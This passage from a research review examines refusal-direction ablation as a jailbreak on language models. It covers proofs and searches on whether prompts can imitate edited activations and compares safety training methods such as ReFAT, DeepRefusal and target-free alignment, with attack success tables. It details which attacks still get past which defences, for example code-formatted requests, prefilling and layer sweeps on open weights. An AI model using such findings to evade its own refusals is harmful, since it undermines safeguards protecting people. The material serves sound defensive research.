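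The differences in some individual models were larger than the averages, and they went in both directions. On JailbreakBench, subtracting the optimised direction instead of the mean difference raised the success rate from 55.0% to 65.2% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 66.6% to 75.6% in Qwen2.5-14B. On StrongREJECT, the optimised direction did worse than the mean difference in Gemma-2-9B (75.4% against 82.7%) and in Qwen2.5-3B (55.9% against 64.1%). The mean difference is therefore not the most damaging direction of its length, at least in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-14B.

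This is better evidence for the worst-case reading than the ranking test. A gradient search over thousands of dimensions could have found a direction far more damaging than a simple difference of averages, and on most models it didn't. But Wollschläger and colleagues optimized for three things rather than for maximum damage: removing the direction should make the model answer harmful requests, adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it should leave ordinary answers unchanged. Their objective doesn't include subtracting the direction.

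The penalty for changing ordinary answers probably reduces attack success only slightly at its usual weight. In Qwen2.5-3B, weights up to four times as large lowered success only marginally. The search found a more precise direction than the mean difference. Projecting out the optimised direction lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, by 40% less on average than projecting out the mean difference.

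The target answers are a more serious limit. Wollschläger and colleagues obtained these examples of compliance by removing the mean-difference direction from each model and recording the first 30 tokens of its answers. They then searched for a direction that reproduces those answers. A direction trained to imitate mean-difference ablation will tend to match it, so a match isn't evidence that nothing worse exists. The search can also miss the best direction for its own purpose. In Llama-3-8B, using the removal or addition objective alone gave a significantly less effective direction than combining them.

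The mean difference in this comparison had also passed Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure. In Qwen2.5-7B, only one candidate both induced refusal reliably and had acceptably small side effects. ReFAT has no such selection step, so a close match between the optimised direction and the best mean difference doesn't extend to most of the vectors in ReFAT.

Finally, the search produced one direction for all requests, but the worst case in Yu and colleagues' objective can differ between requests. In Gemma-2-2B, Wollschläger and colleagues sampled several directions from a refusal cone, a region in which every direction affects refusal, and kept the most effective one for each request. With few samples, this worked better than the same number of varied attempts with the single optimised direction. The most effective direction therefore differs between requests, which a comparison between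 two fixed directions can't detect.

### Success rates, scores and broken text

Attack success rates can make two internal changes look equally damaging when they aren't. Suppose a model refuses when its safety score is above zero, and a request scores 5. A change that lowers the score to −1 and one that lowers it to −7 both count as successes. If adversarial training raises the starting score to 10 and the changes have the same effects as before, the first leaves the score at 4, so the model refuses, and the second leaves it at −2, so the model answers. A comparison meant to justify a training method should therefore report the scores, or use changes small enough that the model still refuses many requests.

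Scores have the opposite weakness, because they can fall when the model stops working. If the log-probabilities of a refusal and a compliant answer go from −2 and −10 to −40 and −45, their difference drops from 8 to 5, even though the model has become much less likely to write either answer. Large edits can have this effect in practice. *Centered Ablation* (2026), which studies directional ablation in the last layer, varied the strength of an edit along the mean difference in Gemma-2-9B and counted both harmful answers and collapsed outputs on HarmBench.

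| Strength of the edit | Attack success rate | Collapsed outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20.8% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 16.2% | 20% |
| 1.0 | 15.4% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 6.7% | 83% |

Stronger edits produced fewer harmful answers because they increasingly broke the model. The figures come from a single run per setting. A more locally adapted direction did slightly better at the lowest strength, with 22.5% success and 1% collapse, but also broke down as the strength increased. This edit produced harmful answers most often at the weakest strength tested, so a rule that always moves the activation by the full distance can miss the worst case even when the direction is right.

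A direct test of the worst-case reading would search for a separate change for each refused request, at the same layers and tokens as ablation and with the same length at each layer. It would measure how far each change lowers the safety score and whether the model still writes coherent text. If the searched changes lowered the score much more than ablation does, the worst-case reading would be false for that model. If they lowered it about as much, the result would support the reading but not prove it, since a gradient search can miss the worst change.

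## Proofs and searches: can any prompt produce the ablated state?

An attacker who can write prompts but not edit activations needs a prompt with a similar effect to exploit the weakness that ablation reveals. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt gives a model exactly the activations that an edit gives it. But a surrogate doesn't need an exact match, so searches for near matches bear more directly on Yu and colleagues' claim.

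### Why different prompts give different activations

The proof builds on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which shows that a transformer is almost surely injective, meaning that it gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token.

Their argument uses the fact that the activation is a real-analytic function of the model's weights, which means that around every point it equals its own Taylor series. Such a function can't be zero throughout a small region and nonzero elsewhere. Either it is zero everywhere, or its zeros take up no volume, just as a curve takes up no area. For two prompts $s$ and $s'$, let

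$$g(\theta) = \lVert h_\theta(s) - h_\theta(s')\rVert^{2}.$$

The prompts share an activation only if $g(\theta)=0$. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one choice of weights for which $g$ is positive, so $g$ isn't zero everywhere, and the weights that make the two activations equal have zero volume. Developers draw a model's initial weights at random from a continuous distribution, so they have zero chance of drawing such weights. Gradient descent can stretch and bend a region of possible weights, but it doesn't flatten it into a set with zero volume, so the result still holds after training.

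"Almost surely" therefore means with probability one over the random initial weights. Exceptions exist, such as a model in which two tokens have identical embeddings, but someone would have to build such a model on purpose.

### Three theorems about edited activations

Mishra and colleagues apply the same argument to steering, which adds a fixed vector $v$ to the activation at every token, $\tilde h = h + \lambda v$. Setting $\lambda=-1$ and $v=r$ gives the subtraction in ReFAT's training formula. They ask whether the edited activation of one prompt can equal the unedited activation of another, and prove three results.

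The first covers a random $v$. A model accepts a finite number of prompts, so its natural activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A random shift from one of these points has zero probability of landing on another.

The second theorem covers a difference of means. This vector comes from the model's own activations rather than a random draw, but the argument about zeros still works because a difference of finite averages of real-analytic functions is itself real-analytic. The theorem requires at least two prompts in each set because, with one harmful and one harmless prompt, $r$ would be the difference between their activations, and subtracting it from the harmful prompt's activation would give exactly the harmless prompt's activation.

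The third covers a vector chosen to force a match at one token. The match almost surely fails at the next token, because steering adds the same vector at both positions but the difference between the two prompts' activations changes from one position to the next.

The second proof assumes that neither set of prompts has a position where every prompt contains the same token. Chat templates break this assumption by putting the same tokens around every request, and Arditi and colleagues take their vectors from those tokens. This small gap in the proof looks easy to fix, because a token that both sets share contributes equally to both averages and cancels in the subtraction.

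The theorems also don't directly cover projection, which changes each activation by a different amount. But projection to zero sets the refusal coordinate to exactly zero, so a natural activation could match the result only if its own refusal coordinate were exactly zero. The same kind of argument should rule that out almost surely.

### How little an exact mismatch shows

The theorem for random vectors also applies to a shift of length $10^{-9}$, which would have no visible effect on the model's answers. Similarly, a random real number is almost surely irrational, yet there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. Prompts are finite in number, so their activations can't come arbitrarily close to every possible activation, but the theorems would still hold if some prompt produced an activation close enough to the ablated one for the model to behave the same way.

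Exact equality would also be too strict a standard for comparing prompts with each other. Because the map from prompts to activations is injective, two successful suffixes for the same request give different activations. No prompt could stand in for any other under this standard, even if both drew the same answer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof from activations to next-token probabilities.

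Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in pairs and found no two with the same last-token activation. But halfway through Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair were only 0.129 apart. For comparison, the prompts in Yu and colleagues' plot for layer 16 of the related Llama-3-8B-Instruct spread over about 8 units.

For a surrogate, the useful quantity is the distance $\varepsilon$ from the ablated activations $H'$ to the nearest activations that a prompt can produce. If the safety score $z$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, that nearest prompt satisfies

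$$z(H_{\text{prompt}}) \le z(H') + L\varepsilon.$$

Suppose ablation lowers the score to −4 and $L$ is 1.5. A prompt within 2 units of the ablated state scores at most −1, so the model answers. If the nearest prompt is 4 units away, the bound is +2, so the model could either refuse or answer. When $\varepsilon=0$, this argument gives the earlier lower bound on the damage that prompts can do. The theorems show only that $\varepsilon$ is almost surely above zero, and Mishra and colleagues leave its size to future work.

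A prompt can easily bring the refusal coordinate alone to the harmless level, because harmless prompts are at that level on average, by definition. The ablated state combines that value with the rest of a harmful request's activation. The practical question is how far a prompt can lower the coordinate while the model still represents the request's content.

Mishra and colleagues correctly conclude that a prompt won't necessarily succeed where an edit does. They report a model trained with latent adversarial training that resisted a simple prefilling attack but not steering. But the theorems don't imply that prompts would fail, because a prompt can produce the same behaviour from a different internal state.

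### Searching for an exact match

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B-it. They tested two edits on ten prompts each. One edit subtracted a refusal vector, and the other added a vector for an "evil" persona.

One search used SIPIT, an algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its activations. Each activation depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so SIPIT tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, keeps that token, and moves to the next position. Nikolaou and colleagues used it to recover all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small. The method still works when the observed activations are off by up to half the smallest gap between the activations that candidate tokens produce.

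SIPIT recovered the original prompts from natural activations in all three models. With edited activations, it failed at the first token every time. That failure is weak evidence about attacks. The activation at the first position depends only on the first token, so it has only as many possible values as the vocabulary has tokens, and in a chat the template usually fixes that token. The search also covers only prompts of the original length, whereas many attacks add text.

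Mishra and colleagues also tried taking the closest token at each position instead of requiring a match. This usually returned the original prompt, even with stronger edits, and the model responded as usual. Changing a request one token at a time therefore doesn't seem to move its activations toward the edited state.

The other main search allowed longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests, each with an answer from the edited model, before the test request. They then compared the activations on the test request and its answer with those that the edit produced on the same text. Llama-3.2-1B refused less often with more examples, and with 32 or 64 it often stopped refusing. But its activations moved further from the edited ones, and they were closest with no examples. In the other two models, the distance rose only slightly.

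Mishra and colleagues infer that the examples defeat refusal differently from the edit. They may be right, but the total distance doesn't establish it, because much of the movement may be unrelated to refusal, as with the attack shifts measured earlier. For example, if the edit moves an activation 4 units, a prompt that makes three quarters of that change and also moves the activation 10 units in other directions ends up about 10 units from the edited state, while the plain request is 4 units from it. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the refusal coordinate for each number of examples, which the paper doesn't report.

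The compliance measure is also loose, because it counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase. In one printed sample, the model with 64 examples answered a hacking request with a programme to promote a secure network.

Mishra and colleagues tried several other methods in preliminary tests. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote instructions to repeat the edited model's answer, but the model still refused. When they instructed Llama-3.2-1B to copy such an answer, it did so word for word but with different activations, so the same text can come from different internal states. They also optimised soft tokens, free vectors that take the place of token embeddings. These also failed to reproduce the edited model's answers, even though they are less constrained than text and the theorems don't apply to them. The failures may therefore be due to the search method as much as to limits on what prompts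 can produce.

### Searching for a near match

In the ETH Zürich bachelor's thesis *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) tests approximate reachability more directly. Akar adds a vector to the activations in four layers, at the template tokens between the request and the answer, and records the resulting activations. A GCG-style search then looks for a 20-token suffix that, without the added vector, brings the activations at those positions as close as possible to the recorded ones.

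Akar tried this with a vector that makes the model answer in German and with a negated refusal vector. For Gemma-2-2B, there are results both for the edit and for suffixes optimised separately for each request:

| Behaviour and measure | Edit applied directly | Suffix that imitates the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in German (30 prompts) | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| No stock refusal phrase (22 harmful requests) | 81.8% | 90.9% |
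| Harmful answer, by HarmBench's classifier (same requests) | 50.0% | 27.3% |

For German, the suffix had nearly the same effect as the edit, and in three other models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, suffixes produced German answers at least 96% of the time. For refusal, the suffix suppressed the stock phrases but led to harmful answers on only 6 of 22 requests, compared with 11 for the edit. A longer search raised the suffix's rate to 31.8%. A single suffix optimised for 22 requests together reached 45.5% on those requests and 31.8% on new ones, so the gap may be partly due to a weak search.

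Akar also found that closeness to the target didn't predict success well. In runs with one suffix for many prompts, the German and refusal suffixes ended up at similar distances from their targets, but the German suffixes worked much better. Some suffixes came close to the refusal target without drawing a harmful answer. A state can be close to the target in Euclidean distance and still differ from it along a direction to which refusal is very sensitive.

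Some of the difficulty comes from having to use real tokens. With a weaker German vector in Gemma-2-2B, soft tokens produced German answers 97% of the time, while real tokens did so 53% of the time. When Akar replaced each soft token with the nearest real one, no answer was in German.

Akar also tested the reverse conversion for German, and adding the suffixes' average shift back as a vector at twice its size produced German answers 80% of the time. Akar didn't repeat this test for refusal. The refusal target is also milder than the ablation used by Arditi and colleagues, which changes every token, including those of the answer. Akar's results therefore show that text can partly imitate a small refusal edit, but they don't show how close it can come to full ablation.

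*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains edits to imitate prompts. Edits across all layers can closely reproduce a prompt's activations in some layers even when their vectors have little similarity to each other. A close match at one layer therefore doesn't show that the edit and the prompt work the same way.

*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) measured how much more control an attacker gets by setting activations than by choosing text. In a model with 70 million parameters, an attacker had to choose about 8 input tokens to dictate one output token. An attacker who could set activations needed about 1/24 of one token's activation vector, so a full vector gave as much control as nearly 200 tokens of text. Per bit the attacker controlled, the two kinds of attack were equally effective to within a factor of two.

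This comparison is more relevant to latent adversarial training than to ablation. Ablation changes only one coordinate per layer and token, so it may be easier to imitate with text. However, Fort's experiments didn't involve refusal.

### Prompting and steering as one shift in belief

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat prompts and edits as two ways to change the same quantity. They suppose that a model has a degree of belief that a concept applies, such as a certain persona. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, while steering changes the prior, the model's belief before it sees any evidence. If $p$ is the probability of an answer that fits the concept, then

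$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

Here $m$ is the strength of the edit, $N$ is the number of examples, and $b$ is the log-odds with no edit and no examples. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ set how strongly the edit and the examples affect the log-odds, and $\alpha$ reduces the effect of each additional example.

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula mainly on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using up to 128 examples and yes-or-no questions about five personas, including psychopathy and moral nihilism. For edit strengths left out of the fitting, its predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities ($r=0.98$). It also predicted how many examples would make the persona's answer more likely than not at a given strength ($r=0.97$). The formula fails when the edit is too strong, and it describes averages over prompts. The main tests didn't include refusals of harmful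 requests.

Mishra and colleagues object that steering can produce internal states that no set of examples reproduces, so steering and prompting with examples aren't mechanistically equivalent. This is compatible with Bigelow and colleagues' formula, which predicts the odds of an answer, because different activations can give the same odds. The agreement in behaviour is encouraging for a surrogate, but it may not be enough for training, since the activations may still differ.

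Suppose the formula did apply to compliance with harmful requests, with $\gamma=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and ablation as an edit of strength 4. In the original model below, ablation raises the log-odds of compliance by 8, as much as 64 examples would. A developer then trains the model to refuse under ablation, which could succeed in two ways.

| Model | $b$ | $a$ | Log-odds of compliance under ablation | Examples that give even odds without ablation |
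|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −6 | 2 | 2 (answers) | 36 |
| Learns to ignore the edit | −6 | 0 | −6 (refuses) | 36 |
| Becomes more reluctant overall | −10 | 2 | −2 (refuses) | 100 |

Both trained models withstand ablation. The one unaffected by the edit can be defeated with as few examples as before training, while the one that refuses more readily takes nearly three times as many. A developer who tested them only under ablation would choose the first, because its log-odds of compliance are lower. Only a test with real prompts would show that it is no safer against examples.

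## Training on ablated activations and testing on real inputs

If ablation can stand in for hostile prompts, a model that learns to refuse under ablation should also resist those prompts. Yu and colleagues tested this with ReFAT in 2024, and Xie and colleagues did so with DeepRefusal in 2025. Both methods made models considerably harder to attack with text. However, a model's resistance to ablation often did not match its resistance to text attacks.

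### How ReFAT trains a model

ReFAT fine-tunes a chat model on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones paired with helpful answers. To limit unnecessary refusals, Yu and colleagues added 150 harmless prompts that sound dangerous from the XSTest test set. Training runs through the data once and updates only LoRA matrices, which are small additions to the model's weights.

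Every four steps, the trainer runs 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts through the current model and recomputes the refusal feature at each layer. With probability 0.5, it then subtracts the feature from the activations of the harmful prompts in the last 75% of the layers. It leaves harmless prompts unedited. The loss, written here with explicit logarithms, has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,q\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_r\mid H_x-R)\big]-(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_r\mid H_x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y_u\mid H_u)\big].$$

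$R$ contains the refusal feature of each edited layer, and $q=0.5$ is the probability of ablation. The first two terms reward a refusal $y_r$ to a harmful request $x$, with and without ablation. The finished model runs unedited, so it also has to refuse with its refusal feature intact. The last term is the utility loss, which rewards a helpful answer $y_u$ to a harmless request $u$. Yu and colleagues tried four values of $q$ from 0.25 to 1 and found that 0.5 gave the best balance between performance on plain requests and on attacked ones.

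If the model's refusal signal moves to a new direction, the next recomputation of the feature should find it, and training will then remove that direction too.

Training subtracts the whole feature, while the ablation test projects activations onto the feature's direction and resets that component, so the test measures resistance to a somewhat different edit. The training formula also defines $H_x$ as the activations at the last token of the user's turn, which, taken literally, means that ReFAT edits only that token.

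### ReFAT against real attacks

Yu and colleagues attacked the trained models with 200 requests from HarmBench and 200 from AdvBench, and averaged the verdicts of three judge models. As a control, they trained each model on the same data without ablation. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | HumanJailbreaks | Ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
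| Llama-3-8B, untrained | 27.1 | 29.9 | 2.1 | 7.1 | 53.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusal training | 28.3 | 29.1 | 1.5 | 7.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, ReFAT | 13.3 | 11.5 | 0.9 | 5.5 | 10.4 |
| Mistral-7B, untrained | 63.5 | 69.7 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 85.6 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal training | 57.5 | 43.4 | 50.1 | 15.3 | 70.0 |
| Mistral-7B, ReFAT | 16.6 | 21.8 | 28.5 | 6.5 | 21.1 |
| Gemma-7B, untrained | 61.4 | 38.4 | 13.0 | 26.2 | 92.8 |
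| Gemma-7B, refusal training | 54.7 | 29.5 | 11.8 | 9.9 | 44.2 |
| Gemma-7B, ReFAT | 11.6 | 8.8 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 18.8 |

How much ablation contributes depends on the attack. Refusal training alone did little against GCG, so nearly all of ReFAT's improvement against that attack comes from ablation. Refusal training accounted for most of the improvement against HumanJailbreaks. It worked as well as ReFAT in Gemma-7B and accounted for 87% of ReFAT's reduction in attack success in Mistral-7B. Against PAIR, it accounted for almost none of the reduction in Llama-3-8B and just over half in Mistral-7B. The evidence that ablation can stand in for worst-case inputs during training is therefore strongest for attacks that optimise a suffix with gradients.

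Before training, ablation was the most successful attack on all three models. After ReFAT, AutoDAN and PAIR succeeded more often than ablation on Mistral-7B, and GCG and PAIR succeeded more often on Llama-3-8B, though the margins were small except for AutoDAN's. One premise of the argument for training on the worst case was that ablation would remain the worst change as the weights changed, which was false for Mistral-7B, at least. The text attacks still became much weaker, so training can help even when that premise is false. But a developer can't treat the success rate under ablation as an upper limit for other attacks.

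In the samples that Yu and colleagues print, the trained Llama-3-8B under ablation opens in a cheerful tone, as the untrained model does, but then declines instead of continuing to harmful content. These are not its usual refusals, because ablation still affects the first words of the answer.

ReFAT had little effect on general ability. MMLU scores changed by less than one point and MT-Bench scores by less than 0.3. The models answered 88–98% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The largest fall was in Mistral-7B, from 92.4% to 88.4%. XSTest is a fairly easy check on over-refusal here because the training data included other prompts from the same test set.

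### Cost and remaining failures

Yu and colleagues count 1.5 forward passes per training step for ReFAT and 2,566 for R2D2. ReFAT's extra half pass matches a batch of 32, because 64 additional prompts every four steps average 16 per step. They trained Gemma-7B with a batch of 8, so those prompts would add two passes per step, still far fewer than R2D2 requires.

ReFAT's speed advantage over a search in activation space is smaller. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) timed one ReFAT edit at 0.24 seconds and one such search, towards a fixed harmful answer, at 0.85 seconds, so ReFAT is about 3.5 times faster by that measure.

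Some GCG prompts still worked against the trained Llama-3-8B. Yu and colleagues print two examples, one in which the model answered in Italian and one in which it answered in very colloquial English. They explain that these contexts differ greatly from the harmless instructions used to compute the refusal feature, and recommend computing it from more varied text. They don't count such cases, so it is unclear how many of the remaining successful attacks involve a change of language or register.

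Changing the language doesn't by itself undo the training. Chen and colleagues trained their own ReFAT models and attacked them with a multilingual method. They scored the answers with StrongREJECT, which here runs from 0 to 100 and rates how much an answer helps with the harmful request. ReFAT lowered the average score from 10.0 to 4.6 in Llama-3-8B and from 34.5 to 10.7 in Mistral-7B. The Italian answer may therefore have depended on the optimised suffix as well as the language.

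### DeepRefusal

Xie and colleagues change the edit and add a second kind of training example. They choose one refusal direction for the whole model, using Arditi and colleagues' selection procedure, and keep it fixed throughout training. At each step, they select each layer with probability 0.5, then each token within a selected layer with probability 0.5. A token in a given layer therefore has a 25% chance of having its component along the direction set to zero. They make these random selections separately for the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream.

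In a model with 32 layers, the chance that a token's residual stream is never projected is $0.75^{32}$, or about 1 in 10,000. Later layers can write the removed component back, so the projections mostly interrupt the refusal signal at random points, and the model has to rebuild it. The published algorithm also applies these edits to harmless prompts and to the tokens of the answer.

The added examples train the model to resist prefilling. Each contains a request followed by the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, and the model learns to continue with a refusal. Xie and colleagues gave these examples a weight of 0.2 in the loss.

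In Llama-3-8B, DeepRefusal reduced the success rate of every attack tested to 2% or less. Some attacks succeeded more often in the other models. Ablation along a direction computed from the trained Llama-2-7B still succeeded 36.9% of the time, although GCG succeeded 6% of the time and code-formatted requests never did. In Mistral-7B, code-formatted requests succeeded 73.5% of the time after DeepRefusal, compared with 86.5% before training and 77.5% after ordinary refusal training. However, ablation along a direction taken from the refusal-trained Mistral-7B never succeeded against the DeepRefusal version.

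The Mistral-7B result shows that resistance to ablation does not ensure resistance to prompts. One would expect this result if the code format erases the evidence of harm before the refusal feature forms, as in the earlier toy model. However, Xie and colleagues do not explain it, and DeepRefusal stopped the same attack in Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. Those two models may have learned to recognise the harm inside the code, or to refuse that kind of prompt altogether. The over-refusal tests can't distinguish these explanations because they contain no harmless requests rewritten in the attack's format.

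### What ablation and prefilled answers each contribute

The component tests on Llama-3-8B and the refusal-training controls show what each part of DeepRefusal does. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

| Training on Llama-3-8B | Ablation | Prefilling | GCG | Code-formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 92.5 | 86.8 | 24.0 | 87.1 |
| Refusals only | 83.5 | 82.7 | 62.0 | 58.8 |
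| Refusals and prefilled answers | 77.7 | 3.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Refusals and ablation | 0.0 | 83.7 | 50.0 | 5.2 |
| Refusals, ablation and prefilled answers | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

When the model was trained without the prefilled examples, ablation attacks never succeeded, but prefilling attacks succeeded as often as they did against a model with ordinary refusal training. Ablation in training therefore gave no protection against an attack that starts after the point where the model would normally have refused. It accounted for nearly all of the protection against code-formatted requests.

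Defending against GCG required both parts. Adding either one to refusal training lowered the attack's success rate from 62% to 50%, while adding both lowered it to 2%. This is possibly because a successful suffix both weakens the refusal signal and gets the model to start with a compliant opening, which it then continues, so a model has to withstand both effects. The GCG tests used only 100 requests, and the success rate against refusal training alone had a standard deviation of 8 points across three random seeds. Some of the 12-point drop from each part alone may therefore be noise, but the drop to 2% is too large to be explained that way.

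These results are hard to reconcile with those of ReFAT, which halved GCG's success in the same model without any prefilled examples. But the two groups' baselines differed. Refusal training more than doubled GCG's success rate in Xie and colleagues' experiments and barely changed it in Yu and colleagues'. The groups also used different LoRA settings, judging procedures and amounts of data, so ablation may have been addressing a different problem in each set of experiments.

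### How much ablation to use

Xie and colleagues also varied the ablation probability in Llama-3-8B while keeping the prefilled examples. They measured over-refusal on 200 harmless prompts that sound risky. All values except the probability are percentages.

| Ablation probability | GCG | Code-formatted | Ablation | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 46.7 | 77.7 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 34.0 | 14.0 | 79.7 | 22.0 |
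| 0.3 | 22.0 | 0.8 | 73.5 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

The model became resistant to text attacks before it became resistant to ablation. With a probability of 0.3, code-formatted requests had almost stopped working and GCG's success rate had fallen by more than half, but ablation still succeeded nearly three quarters of the time. A developer who tested only with ablation would have thought the training had failed. The same developer would have overestimated the model trained without the prefilled examples, which had a perfect score under ablation even though half of the GCG attacks still succeeded against it.

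Raising the probability of ablation above 0.5 barely improved safety and made the model refuse many more harmless prompts. At a probability of 1, training removes the refusal direction from every example, including the harmless ones, so the model is never trained to answer a borderline prompt while the direction is active, as it will be in normal use. This may be why over-refusal reached 49.5%.

Over-refusal also has causes other than ablation. Plain refusal training without prefilled examples produced an over-refusal rate of 39.5% in the same model. DeepRefusal's rate was lower than that of refusal training in Mistral-7B (8.5% against 33.0%) but higher in Gemma-7B (30.5% against 20.0%).

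### Fixed or recomputed directions

ReFAT recomputes its directions during training, but Xie and colleagues report that doing this in DeepRefusal undermines the defence. They found that the recomputed direction was unstable and often failed to meet their two conditions, that adding it causes refusal and that removing it prevents refusal. In Llama-3-8B, training with recomputed directions instead of a fixed one raised the success rate of ablation from 0.2% to 75.8%. Yu and colleagues measured a success rate of only 10.4% in the same model after ReFAT.

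Differences between the tests probably explain part of the gap. Ablation succeeded 92.5% of the time against the untrained model in Xie and colleagues' experiments and 53.3% of the time in Yu and colleagues'. Xie and colleagues ablated a single direction selected for its effect on refusal, while Yu and colleagues ablated a separate, unselected direction at each layer. A model trained on unselected directions could withstand that kind of ablation and still fail against a stronger one.

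The versions compared may also have differed in more than the direction. Prefilling succeeded 76.2% of the time against the version with recomputed directions, almost as often as against the version without prefilled examples. When Xie and colleagues used a different fixed direction for each layer, prefilling succeeded only 0.4% of the time. Either recomputing the direction prevented the model from learning from the prefilled answers, or those answers were missing from that training run.

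The choice matters less for text attacks. Even with recomputed directions, GCG succeeded only 14% of the time and code-formatted requests 7.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues trained three models with ReFAT and with DeepRefusal, and the two methods had nearly the same average scores across seven text-based attacks. They don't report ablation tests, where the two methods would be more likely to differ.

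### Searching for the worst layer

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) for models with public weights. Anyone can ablate such a model, so ablation is a real threat as well as a stand-in for prompts. ART brings back a small search. It trains against ablation at the most damaging layer, according to *Fool's Gold* (2026), which develops another defence for these models. *Fool's Gold* also reports that variants of ablation still succeeded 49–68% of the time in ART's own evaluation. Kuo and colleagues report that ART reduced the success rates of ablation, prefilling and the two combined by 10–20%.

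The choice of layer mattered in their attacks on a Llama-3.1-8B model with SEAM, an earlier safeguard against harmful fine-tuning. A randomly chosen combination of layer and edit strength succeeded on 5% of HarmBench requests, while an attacker who could try all 96 combinations succeeded on 93%. Yu and colleagues describe only one form of ablation in their tests, so the 10.4% for Llama-3-8B may be well below what an attacker with access to the weights could achieve. Fixed attack suites also understate what a determined attacker can do. Kuo and colleagues tried ablation and prefilling on safeguarded models with attack success rates below 10%, and the rates rose to 16–96%.

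Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *INSEP* that ReFAT, DeepRefusal and ART leave harmful and harmless activations easy to tell apart, so an attacker can estimate a new direction from the trained model using other prompts, layers or tokens. INSEP trains the model to make the two groups overlap along the refusal direction, and adds loss terms to preserve its refusals and ordinary answers. Like DeepRefusal, it also trains on responses that start to comply and then refuse. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses ablation, but disables every refusal mechanism found so far, so the model has to learn a new one.

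Brugere and colleagues also warn that a judge can count an evasive or incoherent answer as safe. DeepRefusal's low attack success rates should therefore be read with some caution, because Llama-3-8B's MT-Bench score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 with this training. Ordinary refusal training had already lowered the score to 6.27, so ablation and prefilled answers explain only part of the fall.

### Many different interventions instead of one

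Chen and colleagues drop the refusal feature altogether. They argue that ablation mostly makes a model comply directly, while real attacks also draw out role-play, code and answers in other languages. Their method, target-free latent safety alignment, starts with 64 random directions and adds each one to the activations in layer 10. It measures the average change that each direction causes in layer 20 across eight harmful prompts. These 64 average changes form the columns $c_k$ of a matrix $C$, and a gradient search adjusts the directions to increase its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values:

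$$\lVert C\rVert_* \;\le\; \sum_{k=1}^{64}\lVert c_k\rVert.$$

The nuclear norm equals the sum of the changes' lengths only if the changes are perpendicular to each other. The search therefore favours changes that are large and point in different directions. Two changes of length 3 have a nuclear norm of about 4.2 if they point in the same direction and 6 if they are perpendicular. The objective does not include a measure of harm, but in one ten-step run with 64 directions, the share of harmful outputs rose from 17% to 67%. The model is then trained to refuse under these interventions and to answer harmless prompts as before.

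The comparison covers GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz, TAP (a tree-search method related to PAIR), prompts with examples, the multilingual attack and the code-based CodeChameleon. The first six rows below give StrongREJECT scores, and the last three give the percentage of harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Measure and model | Untrained | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | Target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
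| Average of seven attacks, Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
| Average of seven attacks, Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Average of seven attacks, Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 5.3 |
| CodeChameleon, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.3 | 18.9 | 20.2 | 6.3 |
| CodeChameleon, Llama-3-8B | 22.3 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 8.3 |
| CodeChameleon, Mistral-7B | 25.9 | 22.3 | 22.0 | 8.9 |
| Over-refusal, Qwen2.5-7B | 5.6 | 16.7 | 18.1 | 12.5 |
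| Over-refusal, Llama-3-8B | 10.0 | 29.9 | 32.3 | 19.5 |
| Over-refusal, Mistral-7B | 1.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

ReFAT and DeepRefusal again worked well on average but barely helped against code-based attacks. Target-free training lowered the CodeChameleon score to 6–9, which suggests that the attack exploits changes outside the range of refusal-feature ablation. ReFAT also tripled over-refusal in all three models, a side effect that was hardly visible in Yu and colleagues' XSTest results. However, Chen and colleagues trained the competing methods themselves, and the original developers might have tuned them better.

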